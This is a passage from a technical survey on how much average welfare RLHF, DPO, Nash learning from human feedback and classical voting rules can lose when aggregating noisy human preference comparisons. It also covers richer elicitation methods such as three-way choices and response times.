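No set of rewards can match all three rates, and the likelihood gives the least weight to the pair that rarely appears. The fitted rewards therefore match the comparisons with c almost perfectly but get the comparison between a and b wrong. This error matters because the KL limit effectively restricts the model to a and b. Without the limit, RLHF would choose c and the error would do no harm.

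The loss is larger if a is worth less. Suppose that c's share of the comparisons is as high as necessary, and that b has only just enough supporters to stay ahead of a. As a's value to the large group shrinks towards zero, the ratio of a's welfare to b's approaches

(σ(β) − ½) / (βσ′(β)),

where σ′(β) is the slope of the logistic curve at β. That slope shrinks like e^−β, so for large β the ratio is about e^β/(2β).

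| β | RLHF's distortion without a limit is at most | With a limit, it is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 5.07 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1,101 |

Gölz and colleagues choose simpler values for their proof. The large group values a at 1/β, the small group makes up 10/(10 + e^β) of the population, and the KL limit is 1. They also split c into at least 4e^β responses that everyone values equally, so that c dominates the comparisons even if developers draw every response equally often. The ratio of a's welfare to b's is then e^β/(10β), or 220 at β = 10.

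### How rare the best response has to be

In the example, c has a much higher reward than a or b, so RLHF uses part of its KL limit to raise the probability of c whenever it can. The full loss occurs only if c is so rare in the reference policy that this achieves nothing. The next table varies how often the reference policy gives c and keeps the population, the comparisons and the KL limit of log 2 fixed.

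| Reference probability of c | Average welfare under RLHF | Best possible within the limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 0.165 | 0.206 | 1.25 |
| 10^−100 | 0.048 | 0.195 | 4.0 |
| 10^−300 | 0.026 | 0.195 | 7.6 |

At one in a million, RLHF loses only a fifth of the available welfare. It raises c's probability to about 7%, and c is valuable enough that this makes up for most of the welfare lost by confusing a and b. The rewards for a and b are also close, so RLHF gains little by using its limited movement from the starting point to shift probability between them.

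The proof by Gölz and colleagues requires a reference probability below exp(−2e^β), which is about 10^−129 at β = 5. The exponential theorem is therefore correct, but it relies on a reference policy that almost never produces the responses people were asked about.

### When the two responses in a comparison are not independent

RLHF can do even worse if developers don't draw the two responses in each comparison independently. In the earlier chain example, developers compared each response only with its neighbors, and the loss had no upper limit even when the model was free to move far from its starting point.

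In the proof by Gölz and colleagues, the data include every pair of responses, but nearly all the comparisons are between neighbors. The few comparisons between distant responses contradict the fitted rewards but don't change them much. A developer could end up with similar data by comparing each new version of a model only with the version before it.

The problem here comes from which responses are compared with each other. Nearly every response in the chain appears equally often in the comparisons, and the reference policy can produce each one with the same frequency. Matching these frequencies therefore isn't enough if the pairs follow a pattern.

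### Do the comparisons match what the model produces?

When developers do draw pairs independently, the exponential example depends on a mismatch between μ, the distribution from which they draw responses to compare, and the reference policy π_ref. Gölz and colleagues identified this mismatch, and in 2025 they left open how much RLHF can lose when μ and π_ref are the same. They knew only that Borda's lower bound still applies, so the distortion is at least close to β when β is large. An upper bound was harder to find because, under a KL limit, the outcome depends on the size of the differences between rewards as well as on their order.

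*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney et al., 2026) answers this question for RLHF with *reward clipping*, a modification that cuts off extreme fitted rewards before optimising the policy. Its main conclusion is that exponential welfare loss results from the mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF.

Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under μ and π_ref. If some response is 1,000 times as likely under μ as under π_ref, B must be at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9. They prove upper and lower bounds on distortion for several ranges of the KL penalty's strength. In a range they call representative, distortion is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. When μ and π_ref are identical, it is at most of order β.

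Brodkey and colleagues' matched result holds when developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from the reference policy, β is at least 1, and the number of comparisons used to fit the rewards goes to infinity. RLHF then achieves at least a constant times 1/β of the best average welfare possible within the limit on distance from the reference policy. This guarantee has the same order as the best possible one, 1/D(β), but the constants may differ.

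The public summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the matched case more generously, saying RLHF can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". This is fair only if β is small or "best possible" means the best that any method could guarantee from comparisons. At β = 10, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than 20% of the best average welfare.

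### Why matching helps

It is easier to see why a match matters with IPO, the variant of preference training that maximises average win rates directly. Let π be the policy that IPO selects under a KL limit, and let π* be the policy with the highest average welfare within that limit. Let B(π) be the average Borda score of responses drawn from π, which is π's win rate against μ.

1. Since π* is within the limit and IPO preferred π, B(π) is at least B(π*). The argument that Alipour and Goyal used for the Borda winner then gives W(π*) − W(μ) ≤ D(β)W(π).
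2. The reference policy is also within the limit, so B(π) is at least B(π_ref). If μ and π_ref are the same, B(π_ref) is exactly ½, because a policy wins half of its comparisons against itself. By the same argument as before, W(μ) ≤ D(β)W(π).
3. Adding the two inequalities gives W(π*) ≤ 2D(β)W(π).

In the matched case, IPO therefore has the same upper bound under any KL limit as Borda has without one. Step 2 fails in the example with a, b and c, where the reference policy wins only about 3% of its comparisons against μ. The compared responses can then be worth far more than anything training can reach.

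This argument doesn't cover RLHF, because RLHF maximises average reward instead of average win rate. The two can differ greatly for unpopular responses. Against an opponent with a reward of 0, a drop in win rate from 50% to 47% lowers the fitted reward by 0.12, while a drop from 3.1% to 0.1% lowers it by 3.5. RLHF may therefore give up a lot elsewhere to avoid a response whose win rate is only slightly lower.

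Clipping limits the effect of such extremes. In the example, suppose developers replace any reward below −3 with −3. The rewards of a and b become equal, so RLHF no longer shifts probability from one to the other. Even if c has a reference probability of 10^−300, the ratio falls from 7.6 to about 1.8. A cutoff of −4 would have changed nothing, so the benefit depends on the cutoff developers choose.

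Reshaping rewards before optimisation is an established technique, usually used to stop models from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares several ways of doing it. Because the technique is established, the assumption of clipping is less artificial than it may seem. But the upper bounds of Oko and colleagues apply to RLHF with clipping, so they don't settle how much welfare ordinary RLHF can lose when the distributions match.

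### Can both results be right?

The exponential lower bound is consistent with the upper bound of order βB because B grows with β in the lower-bound proof. In that proof, by Gölz and colleagues, μ puts nearly all its probability on c, while π_ref gives c a probability below exp(−2e^β). B is therefore at least about 2e^β, so βB is larger than the exponential loss in the proof.

The example also suggests why the logarithm of the ratio matters rather than the ratio itself. Raising a response from a tiny probability ε to a probability q uses roughly q · log(1/ε) of the KL limit. With a limit of log 2, the model can reach a probability of about 0.7 / log(1/ε). Making c a million times rarer adds only 13.8 to the denominator, so RLHF can still give c some of the time, and c's high welfare limits the total loss.

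In practice, the size of B depends on where the responses came from. If developers draw both responses in each pair from the fine-tuned model and then use that model as the reference policy, the distributions match. This is the natural way to run a first round of RLHF, and the result of Oko and colleagues describes it much better than the exponential example does. Small differences between them are still likely, for instance if developers sample with extra randomness to get more varied pairs or discard the worst responses before anyone sees them.

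Many researchers instead reuse comparisons of responses that other models wrote. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* trains Google's Gemma2-2B on two such public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. B can then be large, because differences in probability build up over the length of a response. If the other model typically gives each token 1.65 times the probability that the reference policy does, the log ratio grows by 0.5 per token and reaches 100 after 200 tokens. At β = 5, a bound of order βB is then of order 500, which is too large to guarantee much.

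This calculation may exaggerate the danger. The result in the example depended on the total probability of all responses like c, however they were worded. Two models may phrase their answers differently but give the same kinds of answer about equally often. Developers can also reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the source of the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses in the dataset.

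*Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes repeated rounds of training, in which the trained policy generates the data for the next reward model. If developers also make that policy the new reference, the distributions match again in every round. If they keep the original reference, the distributions differ, but the penalty limits the mismatch. The trained policy is proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ), so the log ratio between it and the reference is at most the range of the rewards divided by λ. With rewards that span 5 points and λ = 0.5, B is at most 10 after the first round.

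In this loop, the policy influences what future reward models learn. Gauthier and colleagues show that standard iterative RLHF can cause what they call alignment collapse because it ignores that influence when it updates the policy. This danger has little to do with B. Neither distortion result covers the policy's influence, because both treat the source of the comparisons as fixed.

The evidence thus suggests a loss of order β when a model is trained on its own independently sampled responses, at least with clipping. The exponential result is more useful as a warning about old or borrowed comparison data. Even with such data, the loss should be moderate unless the reference policy almost never produces the kinds of response that people compared.

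### When DPO gives the same policy as RLHF

All the results of Gölz and colleagues for RLHF also hold for DPO, including the exponential bound. DPO only rewrites RLHF's objective in terms of the policy, so both methods return the same policy if they use the same λ. This is true even if people disagree and no single Bradley–Terry model describes their preferences.

The equivalence holds only if training can set the probability of each response separately. A real language model has a fixed number of parameters that affect many responses, so it cannot represent the policies that correspond to some reward functions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2026) shows that DPO can then reverse the order of preferences, lower the policy's average reward and become highly sensitive to which pairs appear in the data.

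A small example shows how all three can happen. Suppose everyone has the same rewards (1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C) and chooses by the Bradley–Terry model. The reference policy gives each response one-third of the time, and λ is 1. The policy has a single parameter t > 0 and must give A, B and C probabilities in the ratio 1 : t : t². Raising t above 1 moves probability towards C, but it also makes B more likely than A.

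If 98% of the comparisons are between A and B, DPO mostly fits people's preference for A over B. The result is t = 0.41, so the policy gives A 63% of the time, B 26% and C 11%. C is everyone's favourite but is now the least likely response, and the average reward drops from 1.33 to 0.95.

With enough comparisons, RLHF with an unrestricted reward model recovers all three rewards from the same data. Policy optimisation then weights those rewards by how often the policy gives each response, and the number of times each pair appeared in the data no longer matters. The resulting t is about 12, so the policy gives C 92% of the time and the average reward rises to about 2.76. If the policy could set each probability separately, DPO would have found the same policy as RLHF despite the uneven data.

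*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proposes AuxDPO, which adds variables to the DPO formula so that it can fit preferences that the policy alone can't represent. This moves the result closer to RLHF's, and AuxDPO outperformed DPO in tests on small artificial problems and on language models. But AuxDPO can't bring DPO closer to average welfare than RLHF's rewards allow, and when people disagree, those rewards may still rank b above a.

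## Which method comes closest to the best possible guarantee?

RLHF gives each response a single reward that depends on which other responses it was compared with. *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), introduced by Rémi Munos and colleagues, instead uses the win rate of every pair of responses to look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion is at most D(β), with or without a KL limit. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion, so NLHF has the best possible worst-case guarantee in this model.

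### A game between two lotteries

Suppose two players each name a response. The first player receives, and the second pays, the margin by which the first response beats the second:

M(x, y) = 2p(x ≻ y) − 1.

A 60% win rate is therefore a margin of 20 points. Both players may randomise, and a *maximal lottery* is an optimal strategy in this game, meaning a lottery whose worst average margin against any opponent is as high as possible. Neither player can guarantee a positive average margin, because the other has the same options and could copy the lottery, making the average margin zero. By the minimax theorem, the best average margin a player can guarantee is zero, so a maximal lottery never loses on average.

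If one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In a cycle it has to mix. The earlier population in which RLHF did badly at β = 5 contains such a cycle. The average welfare was 0.254 for A, 0.19 for each of the 48 wordings of B, and 0.081 for C. A beats C by 14.5 points, C beats B by 1.09 and B beats A by 0.66. If the lottery gives the three answers probabilities a, b and c, its average margin is zero against each of them when

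- 0.66b − 14.5c = 0 (against A);
- 1.09c − 0.66a = 0 (against B);
- 14.5a − 1.09b = 0 (against C).

The solution is 7% for A, 89% for B and 4% for C. B gets most of the probability because it loses to C only narrowly, and a small chance of drawing A, which beats C easily, is enough to offset that loss. The lottery's average welfare is 0.19, a factor of 1.34 lower than always giving A. RLHF picked C and lost a factor of 3.1. The number of wordings of B led to RLHF's poor choice, but it doesn't change B's total probability in the lottery, which divides the 89% among the wordings.

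In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives this formula for error-free rankings. For the groups of 40, 35 and 25, it produces the same 50%, 20% and 30% as before.

### Why Nash learning achieves D(β)

In NLHF, two policies play this game, and both must stay within the KL limit. The solution is a policy π that no other policy within the limit beats on average. Without the limit, the solution is a maximal lottery. The proof that its distortion is at most D(β) uses the linearisation lemma only once.

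1. The two players have the same options, and the margin of x over y is minus the margin of y over x. The best margin a player can guarantee is therefore zero, as before. The minimax theorem still applies because the policies within the limit form a closed convex set.
2. It follows that π wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy within the limit. One of those is π*, the policy with the highest average welfare, so p(π ≻ π*) ≥ ½.
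3. The linearisation lemma holds for every pair of responses. Averaging it over responses drawn from π and π* gives p(π ≻ π*) − ½ ≤ β(LW(π) − ℓW(π*)).
4. The left side is at least zero, so W(π*) ≤ (L/ℓ)W(π) = D(β)W(π).

Borda's rule has a weaker guarantee because its winner only has to do well against an average opponent. The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy, including π*, even though nobody knows which policy π* is.

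Gölz and colleagues consider a person who picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and D(β) is 2.34, so NLHF guarantees 43% of the best average welfare.

The proof doesn't depend on the distribution from which developers draw comparisons. That distribution affects how precisely they can estimate each win rate, but not the win rate itself. In the earlier example with a, b and c, people chose a over b 71% of the time, yet RLHF gave b the higher reward because developers rarely compared the two. NLHF uses the 71% directly. If c is rare enough in the reference policy, NLHF outputs a nearly all the time and loses almost no welfare. The bound also holds when developers choose the two responses in a pair together rather than independently, a practice that can make RLHF's distortion unbounded. But developers must compare every pair at least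 occasionally. In the chain where they compared only neighbors, NLHF would have no win rates for the other pairs.

The reference policy and the KL limit affect the proof only by determining which policies the players may use. The proof works for any closed convex set of policies, so it also covers other ways of keeping a model close to its starting point, such as a limit on chi-squared divergence.

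In practice, developers usually penalise each player for KL divergence instead of limiting it. As with RLHF, a policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under some limit. Penalised NLHF therefore achieves at least 1/D(β) of the welfare of any policy that is no farther from the reference than the trained policy is.

### How much data the guarantee needs

With limited data, developers only have estimates of the win rates. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, π might win only ½ − ε of its comparisons against π*, and the guarantee becomes

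W(π) ≥ W(π*)/D(β) − 4ε/β.

At β = 5, an error of two percentage points reduces welfare by at most 0.016. That hardly matters if the best policy has a welfare of 0.5. But in the population used to prove the lower bound, the best response has a welfare of only 0.0247, and an error of this size would eliminate the guarantee.

Gölz and colleagues show how ε depends on the number of people n, the number of comparisons d that each person makes, and the probability μ_min of sampling the rarest response. Ignoring logarithms, the main term shrinks in proportion to

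1/√(n · min(1, d·μ_min²)).

Asking each person more questions helps only until d·μ_min² reaches 1, after which only adding people helps. μ_min is squared because both responses in a pair may be rare. If developers sample 1,000 responses equally often, each pair accounts for two in every million comparisons. Estimating each win rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 10,000 comparisons per pair, or five billion in total.

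Developers who use NLHF therefore train a *preference model*, which predicts the winner for any two responses, including pairs that nobody has compared. Its prediction errors count towards ε.

### How other voting rules do with noisy rankings

Alipour and Goyal compare several familiar rules when people rank all m responses with some randomness. In their Plackett–Luce model, a response with utility u has strength e^(βu), so choices between any two responses follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. In the table, "for large β" marks bounds that hold only in the limit or once β is large enough. The last column applies the bounds and constructions to β = 10 and m = 10,000.

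| Rule | Distortion at least | Distortion at most | β = 10, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | D(β), for large m | D(β) | 5.0 |
| Borda | about β, for large β | 2D(β) | 8.0 to 10.0 |
| Copeland | about β, for large β | 2D(β) | 5.0 to 10.0 |
| Any single-winner rule that uses rounded margins | about 5β/8, for large β | depends on the rule | – |
| Plurality Veto | (β ln m)/6, for a range of β | no known bound | at least 15 |
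| Random dictator | about m, for large β | m·e^β | at least 1,368 |
| Plurality | about min(e^β, m)/2 − 1 | smaller of e^(2β)/β and m·e^β/(ln(m − 1) + 2) + 1 | at least 4,999 |

The proof of Copeland's upper bound is similar to the proof of Borda's. The Copeland winner w either beats the best response directly or beats some response y that does. In the second case, y is worth at most D(β) times as much as w, and the best response exceeds y by at most the same amount, so Copeland's distortion is at most 2D(β).

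Copeland's rule ignores the size of each victory. In the example with 48 wordings of B, it picks C, as RLHF did, because C narrowly beats all 48 and C's clear defeat by A counts as only one loss.

Rounding the margins discards less, but it still leaves a single-winner rule unable to match the maximal lottery. Suppose that β is 100 and

- 5.7% of people value Y at 1, X at 0.95 and Z at 0;
- 3.7% value X at 1, Y at 0 and Z at 0.0016;
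- 90.6% value Z at 0.0016 and the other two at 0.

Z beats Y, Y beats X and X beats Z, each with a win rate of about 51%. A rule that treats these three margins as equal cannot distinguish the responses, so it may pick Z, although X is worth about 60 times as much. A lottery that picks each response with probability 1/3 has an expected welfare of at least a third of X's. Alipour and Goyal leave open how well a single-winner rule could do if it used exact margins or the full rankings.

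The random dictator and plurality use only first choices, and errors in first choices add up when there are many responses, as they did in a common space. Suppose everyone values x at 1 and the other 9,999 responses at 0. At β = 5, x wins 99.3% of its pairwise comparisons, but a person ranks it first only 1.5% of the time. The random dictator therefore delivers about 1/68 of the available welfare, even though everyone agrees. For any fixed β, the ratio of available to delivered welfare grows in proportion to the number of responses, m.

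Plurality would choose correctly in that case, since x is still ranked first more often than any other response. It fails when good responses split the vote. Suppose 1% of people value W at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 99% value W at 0 and each of the other 9,999 responses at 1. At β = 5, W is ranked first 0.015% of the time and each other response 0.010% of the time. W therefore wins, although every other response has 99 times its average value and would beat it in 98% of comparisons.

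Plurality Veto gives too much weight to last places. In Alipour and Goyal's construction, half the people value the best response at 0.5. The other half get nothing from it and almost nothing from any other response. With β = 10 and 10,000 responses, this nearly indifferent half puts the best response last 0.056% of the time, more than five times as often as any other response. The best response gets about four times as many last places as first places, so it loses all its points, and the winner is worth about 1/15 as much. For 10,000 responses, their proof covers β between about 9 and 360.

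This order of methods is very different from the ones for exact rankings. On the unit-sum scale, plurality and the random dictator had a guarantee, while Copeland, Borda and the maximal lottery had none. In a common space, Plurality Veto and the random dictator had better guarantees than Copeland.

The noise, not the choice of scale, causes the change. Utilities that sum to 1 also lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bounds in the table apply to them too. As people become more consistent, the bounds for the pairwise rules rise without limit, and the methods eventually return to their earlier ranking.

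### What Nash learning costs

NLHF picks its answer at random when majority preferences form a cycle. With three equal groups in a cycle, it gives each answer with equal probability. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers even if they want the same thing, and Pásztor and colleagues point out that this is undesirable where consistency matters. This drawback is hard to avoid, because always giving the same answer makes single-winner rules vulnerable to cases like the one with X, Y and Z.

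NLHF is also harder to train than RLHF. RLHF maximises a fixed reward, while NLHF has to find a policy that does well against an opponent that is also learning. In the cycle of A, B and C, the best reply to A is B, to B is C, and to C is A, so players who keep switching to the best reply never settle. Algorithms avoid this by taking small steps and averaging the policies from all rounds, or by adding a penalty that keeps the players near a reference policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method based on DPO that needs neither a separate solver for the game nor a trained preference model.

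Another option is to solve a small version of the game for each prompt. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, draw N responses from a model, run a preference model on every pair, and compute the maximal lottery over those N. With 64 responses, that takes 2,016 queries per prompt. They measure the result by its *duality gap* g, which is zero for an exact equilibrium. No opponent wins more than ½ + g/2 of its comparisons against the policy, so by the argument above, the gap lowers average welfare by at most 2g/β.

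Hosseini and colleagues prove that g is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error on responses drawn from the original model, and C is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. They also show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But g can never exceed 1, so with 1,000 equally likely responses the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/3,000. A language model can give so many different responses that the bound guarantees nothing.

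Finally, D(β) is a guarantee about the average over the whole population, so a policy can meet it while giving some group of users almost nothing.

### Do models trained this way do better?

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can evaluate a trained model by how often human raters or a judge model prefer its answers to another model's. This win rate does not measure welfare, since a response can win most of its comparisons and still have the lower average welfare. The experiments so far report win rates, mostly from AI judges, so they test whether Nash methods can be trained and whether judges prefer the answers, but they do not measure distortion.

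Hosseini and colleagues tested their method on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with 64 sampled responses per prompt. An AI judge compared the answers with the datasets' reference answers, counting draws as half a win. The method raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 63% to 74% on summaries, from 44% to 69% on general questions and from 24% to 49% on instructions. On summaries, it matched a version of the model trained with DPO.

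Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt a training method called Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers per prompt, GPT-4o scored them along with its own answer, and a DPO update trained the model on pairs with clearly different scores. The length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o rose from 32% to 45%, compared with 37% for ordinary DPO on an existing dataset. Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 7% to 18%, but stayed at 7% with ordinary DPO.

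These gains are weak evidence about Nash learning itself, because GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, each result comes from a single run in 2024, and Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. Tsai and colleagues also state that the practical method does not inherit the guarantees of the theory it approximates. The method trains on finite samples and keeps one final model instead of a mixture of all rounds. A more fundamental problem is that GPT-4o gives each answer a single score, so the training pairs for a prompt can never form the cycles that would require a Nash policy to randomise.

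Pásztor and colleagues propose a sequential alternative, *Stackelberg learning*, in which a "leader" gives a response and a "follower" sees it and tries to give a better one. The leader therefore looks for a response that is hard to improve on. With the groups of 40, 35 and 25, it picks A, whose worst result is a 40–60 defeat by C. B's worst result is 35–65, and C's is 25–75. Without a KL penalty, the leader never needs to randomise.

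The follower is useful when a person can ask for another answer. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and a user wants one particular response. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include that response 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. With a leader and follower, two answers include it 67% of the time and three always do, because each new answer is the next response in the cycle.

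One experiment used each method to train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a preference model to compare the answers. The Nash policy beat a standard form of RLHF 61% of the time. The leader and the Nash policy were about equal, and the follower beat the Nash policy 59% of the time but required generating a second answer. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusted for answer length, was 45%, against 33% for a DPO version of the same model. Without the adjustment, DPO led by 40% to 34%. DPO was also better at following instructions that a program can check.

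The leader's consistency lowers welfare in the worst case, because it picks a single response even in a cycle. In the example with X, Y and Z, where all three win rates are about 51%, a tiny change in the population could make Z the hardest response to improve on. The leader would then always give Z, which is worth about 1/60 as much as X.

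## Can asking people for more reduce the loss?

NLHF achieves the best guarantee possible with one comparison per person, so a developer who wants a better guarantee needs richer data or stronger assumptions. The developer could ask each person more questions, record how long people take to answer, or ask how strong their preferences are. Papers on these options pursue two aims that are easy to confuse.

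Asking people for more can serve two aims. The first is to identify average welfare. Data *identify* average welfare if any two populations that would produce the same data, with unlimited people, also have the same average welfare. A developer can then find the best response, so the distortion approaches 1 as the data grow. The second aim is to lower the worst-case ratio while several populations still fit the data. Distortion can be low even when the data don't identify average welfare, as with one comparison per person at β = 1, where NLHF's distortion is only 1.08. Data can also identify many facts about a population that have no effect on its average welfare.

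| What each person provides | What the data achieve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | identify average welfare | utilities depend on known features, everyone's weights have the same overall size, any comparison is available |
| Two comparisons | identify the whole distribution of utilities | the same |
| One choice among three | identify the whole distribution of utilities | known features that vary enough, logistic errors |
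| One comparison and its response time | identify average welfare | a specific model of decisions, everyone equally cautious |
| A ranking with strong preferences marked | distortion below 3 for some populations | common space, everyone marks by the same threshold |
| A ranking and a few numbers | lower distortion | numbers mean the same for everyone |

### Indifference or an even split?

Suppose x and y each win half of their comparisons. Everyone may be indifferent and value both at 0.5, or half of the people may value x at 1 and y at 0 while the other half value them the other way round. With one answer per person, the data can't distinguish these populations, because both produce fair coin flips. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves more generally that if half of the population has exactly the opposite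 tastes to the other half, every pair has a win rate of 50%, whatever those tastes are.

Asking the same person twice can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. If errors are independent and β = 5, someone in the divided population gives the same answer both times 98.7% of the time, while an indifferent person does so 50% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares this remedy with letting people abstain.

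The ambiguity does not reduce average welfare in this example, because x and y are worth 0.5 on average in both populations, but it matters for other goals. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both give the same average welfare, but the first gives higher *Nash welfare*, the product of people's utilities. A developer who wants to avoid polarising responses, or to give different people different ones, needs to know whether an even vote comes from a divided population. Average welfare is at risk when the two sides differ in both size and strength of feeling, as when 2.47% of people cared a great deal about response a and the rest slightly preferred anything else.

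### What known features add

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per person can identify average welfare if utilities have enough structure. Each response has d known features, and a person's utility for it is a weighted sum of these features. The weights vary from person to person and may be negative, but their overall size is the same for everyone, so each person can be represented by an arrow θ of length 1. For any direction q, the developer can also find two responses whose features differ in that direction.

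The argument goes as follows, for people who choose without error:

1. A person prefers the first response of a pair if θ points less than 90 degrees away from q.
2. Suppose the developer asks about all directions equally often. The directions this person accepts form the half of the circle, or sphere, centred on θ. By symmetry their average points along θ. If rejected directions count as zero, the average is cθ, where c depends only on the number of features (it is 1/π for two).
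3. Because c is the same for everyone, averaging over the population gives c times the average arrow. To compute it, the developer multiplies each direction by the share of people who accept it and averages the results. That share requires only one answer per person.
4. Dividing by c gives the average weights. Multiplying them by a response's features gives its average welfare.

Suppose the two features are length and warmth. Of the people asked, 60% put a weight of 0.1 on length and 0.995 on warmth, and the other 40% put −0.9 on length and 0.436 on warmth. If two answers are equally warm, the longer one wins by 60 to 40, even though the average weight on length is −0.3. The developer learns this by asking people questions that trade length against warmth. The 60% will give up hardly any warmth for a longer answer, while many of the 40% would accept a colder answer to get a shorter one.

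Much depends on the assumption that all arrows have the same length. Doubling a person's weights changes none of their answers, so the data can't show who cares more overall. The assumption settles this in advance, as the unit-sum scale did. It rules out a population in which most people hardly care about anything, the kind Gölz and colleagues used to prove that no rule can beat D(β).

Being able to choose the questions also matters. Three of the same four researchers earlier proved that even the best lottery rule has a distortion of order √d when people rank a fixed set of responses. A fixed set may not contain the pairs that would reveal how people trade off one feature against another. Ge and colleagues treat producing such pairs as an engineering problem.

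Known features also help if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. In an earlier example, 20% of people preferred x to y by 1 and 80% preferred y to x by 0.15. At β = 5, y won 54% of comparisons, although x had the higher average welfare. Suppose the developer writes two new responses that differ in the same way but only a tenth as much. The utility differences shrink to 0.1 and 0.015, where the logistic curve is nearly straight, and the response that resembles x, which has the higher average welfare, wins 50.95% of comparisons. However, it takes about 2,800 comparisons to reduce the standard error to 0.95 percentage points, the margin by which that response exceeds 50%.

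### Two comparisons, or one choice among three

A second comparison per person doesn't improve on exact average welfare, but in the setting of Ge and colleagues it reveals the rest of the distribution of weights, including how much utilities vary. They prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify this distribution, as is one graded answer that shows whether a person prefers x to y by more than some threshold, for almost any threshold.

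The number of people needed depends heavily on what the developer wants to estimate. Estimating average welfare within a small error ε takes of order d/ε² people, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 410,000 times a constant. Estimating the variance as well takes only slightly more. But when people make only two comparisons each, the bound for averages of products of four weights grows like d^14, which is 10^14 with ten features. Estimating the full distribution is therefore far out of reach in practice, even though it is identifiable in principle.

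Chidambaram and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking each person to choose the best of three responses. They apply a theorem from econometrics, which requires that features vary in every direction around zero, that the responses shown to a person don't depend on that person's tastes, and that extreme weights are rare. Under these conditions, one choice from each person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, even with Bradley–Terry-style errors.

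An experiment compared three-way and pairwise choices using simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made a single choice, and a clustering method trained a separate model for each type it found. For each of the two opposed types, the best model predicted preferences correctly 58% of the time after three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after pairwise ones. For the third type, accuracy fell from 65% with pairwise choices to 63% with three-way ones. Models trained on correctly labelled types reached 71% to 77%, so three-way choices recovered only part of the missing accuracy.

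*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the known features with the assumption that utilities for the responses follow a joint normal distribution across people. Pairwise data can't identify the correlations in that distribution. Suppose A, B and C have the same average utility and the same spread, so every pair splits evenly. C is the favourite of half the population if A and B are nearly identical, but of only a third if tastes for the three are unrelated. Best-of-three choices distinguish these cases, and the paper proves that they identify all the averages and correlations, up to a shift and a change of scale.

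This helps a developer predict what a person will like from their other choices, but it isn't needed to find the response with the highest average utility. A normal distribution is symmetric, so in this model the response with the higher average utility always wins the majority vote. Assuming a normal distribution excludes populations in which the majority chooses the response with lower average utility because a few intense preferences outweigh many mild ones.

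Three-way choices can lower distortion too. Combined with pairwise win rates, they let the developer calculate how often people rank any three responses in each order. The 7/3 guarantee in a common space requires only these frequencies. For example, the share of people who rank i first, j second and k third is the share who prefer j to k minus the share who choose j as the best of the three, because anyone who prefers j to k but doesn't choose j as the best must rank i first.

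### How long people take to answer

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover average welfare from one comparison per person. It relies on the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. While a person considers x and y, evidence accumulates as a random walk that starts at 0 and drifts at a rate equal to the utility difference v. The person chooses x if the walk reaches b first and y if it reaches −b first. The probability of choosing x, regardless of how long the choice takes, is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

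The time people take to choose gives the missing information about how strong their preferences are. At β = 5, someone with a utility difference of 1 takes 2.5 units of time on average to choose, and someone with a difference of 0.1 takes 6.1. In the population where 2.47% of people cared strongly about a and every win rate was 50%, people who choose a would decide about 3% faster on average than people who choose the alternative.

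The method turns each answer into an estimate of that person's utility difference. The choice gives the sign, and a formula based on b gives the size from the response time. At β = 5, an answer after 1 unit of time counts as 2.1, and an answer after 6 units counts as 0.07. Individual estimates are very noisy (2.1 is more than twice the largest possible difference, which is 1), but they are right on average for every v, so their mean across the population approaches the true difference in average welfare. The developer can estimate b from how rare very fast answers are. In this model, distortion falls from at least D(β) to 1 as the data grow.

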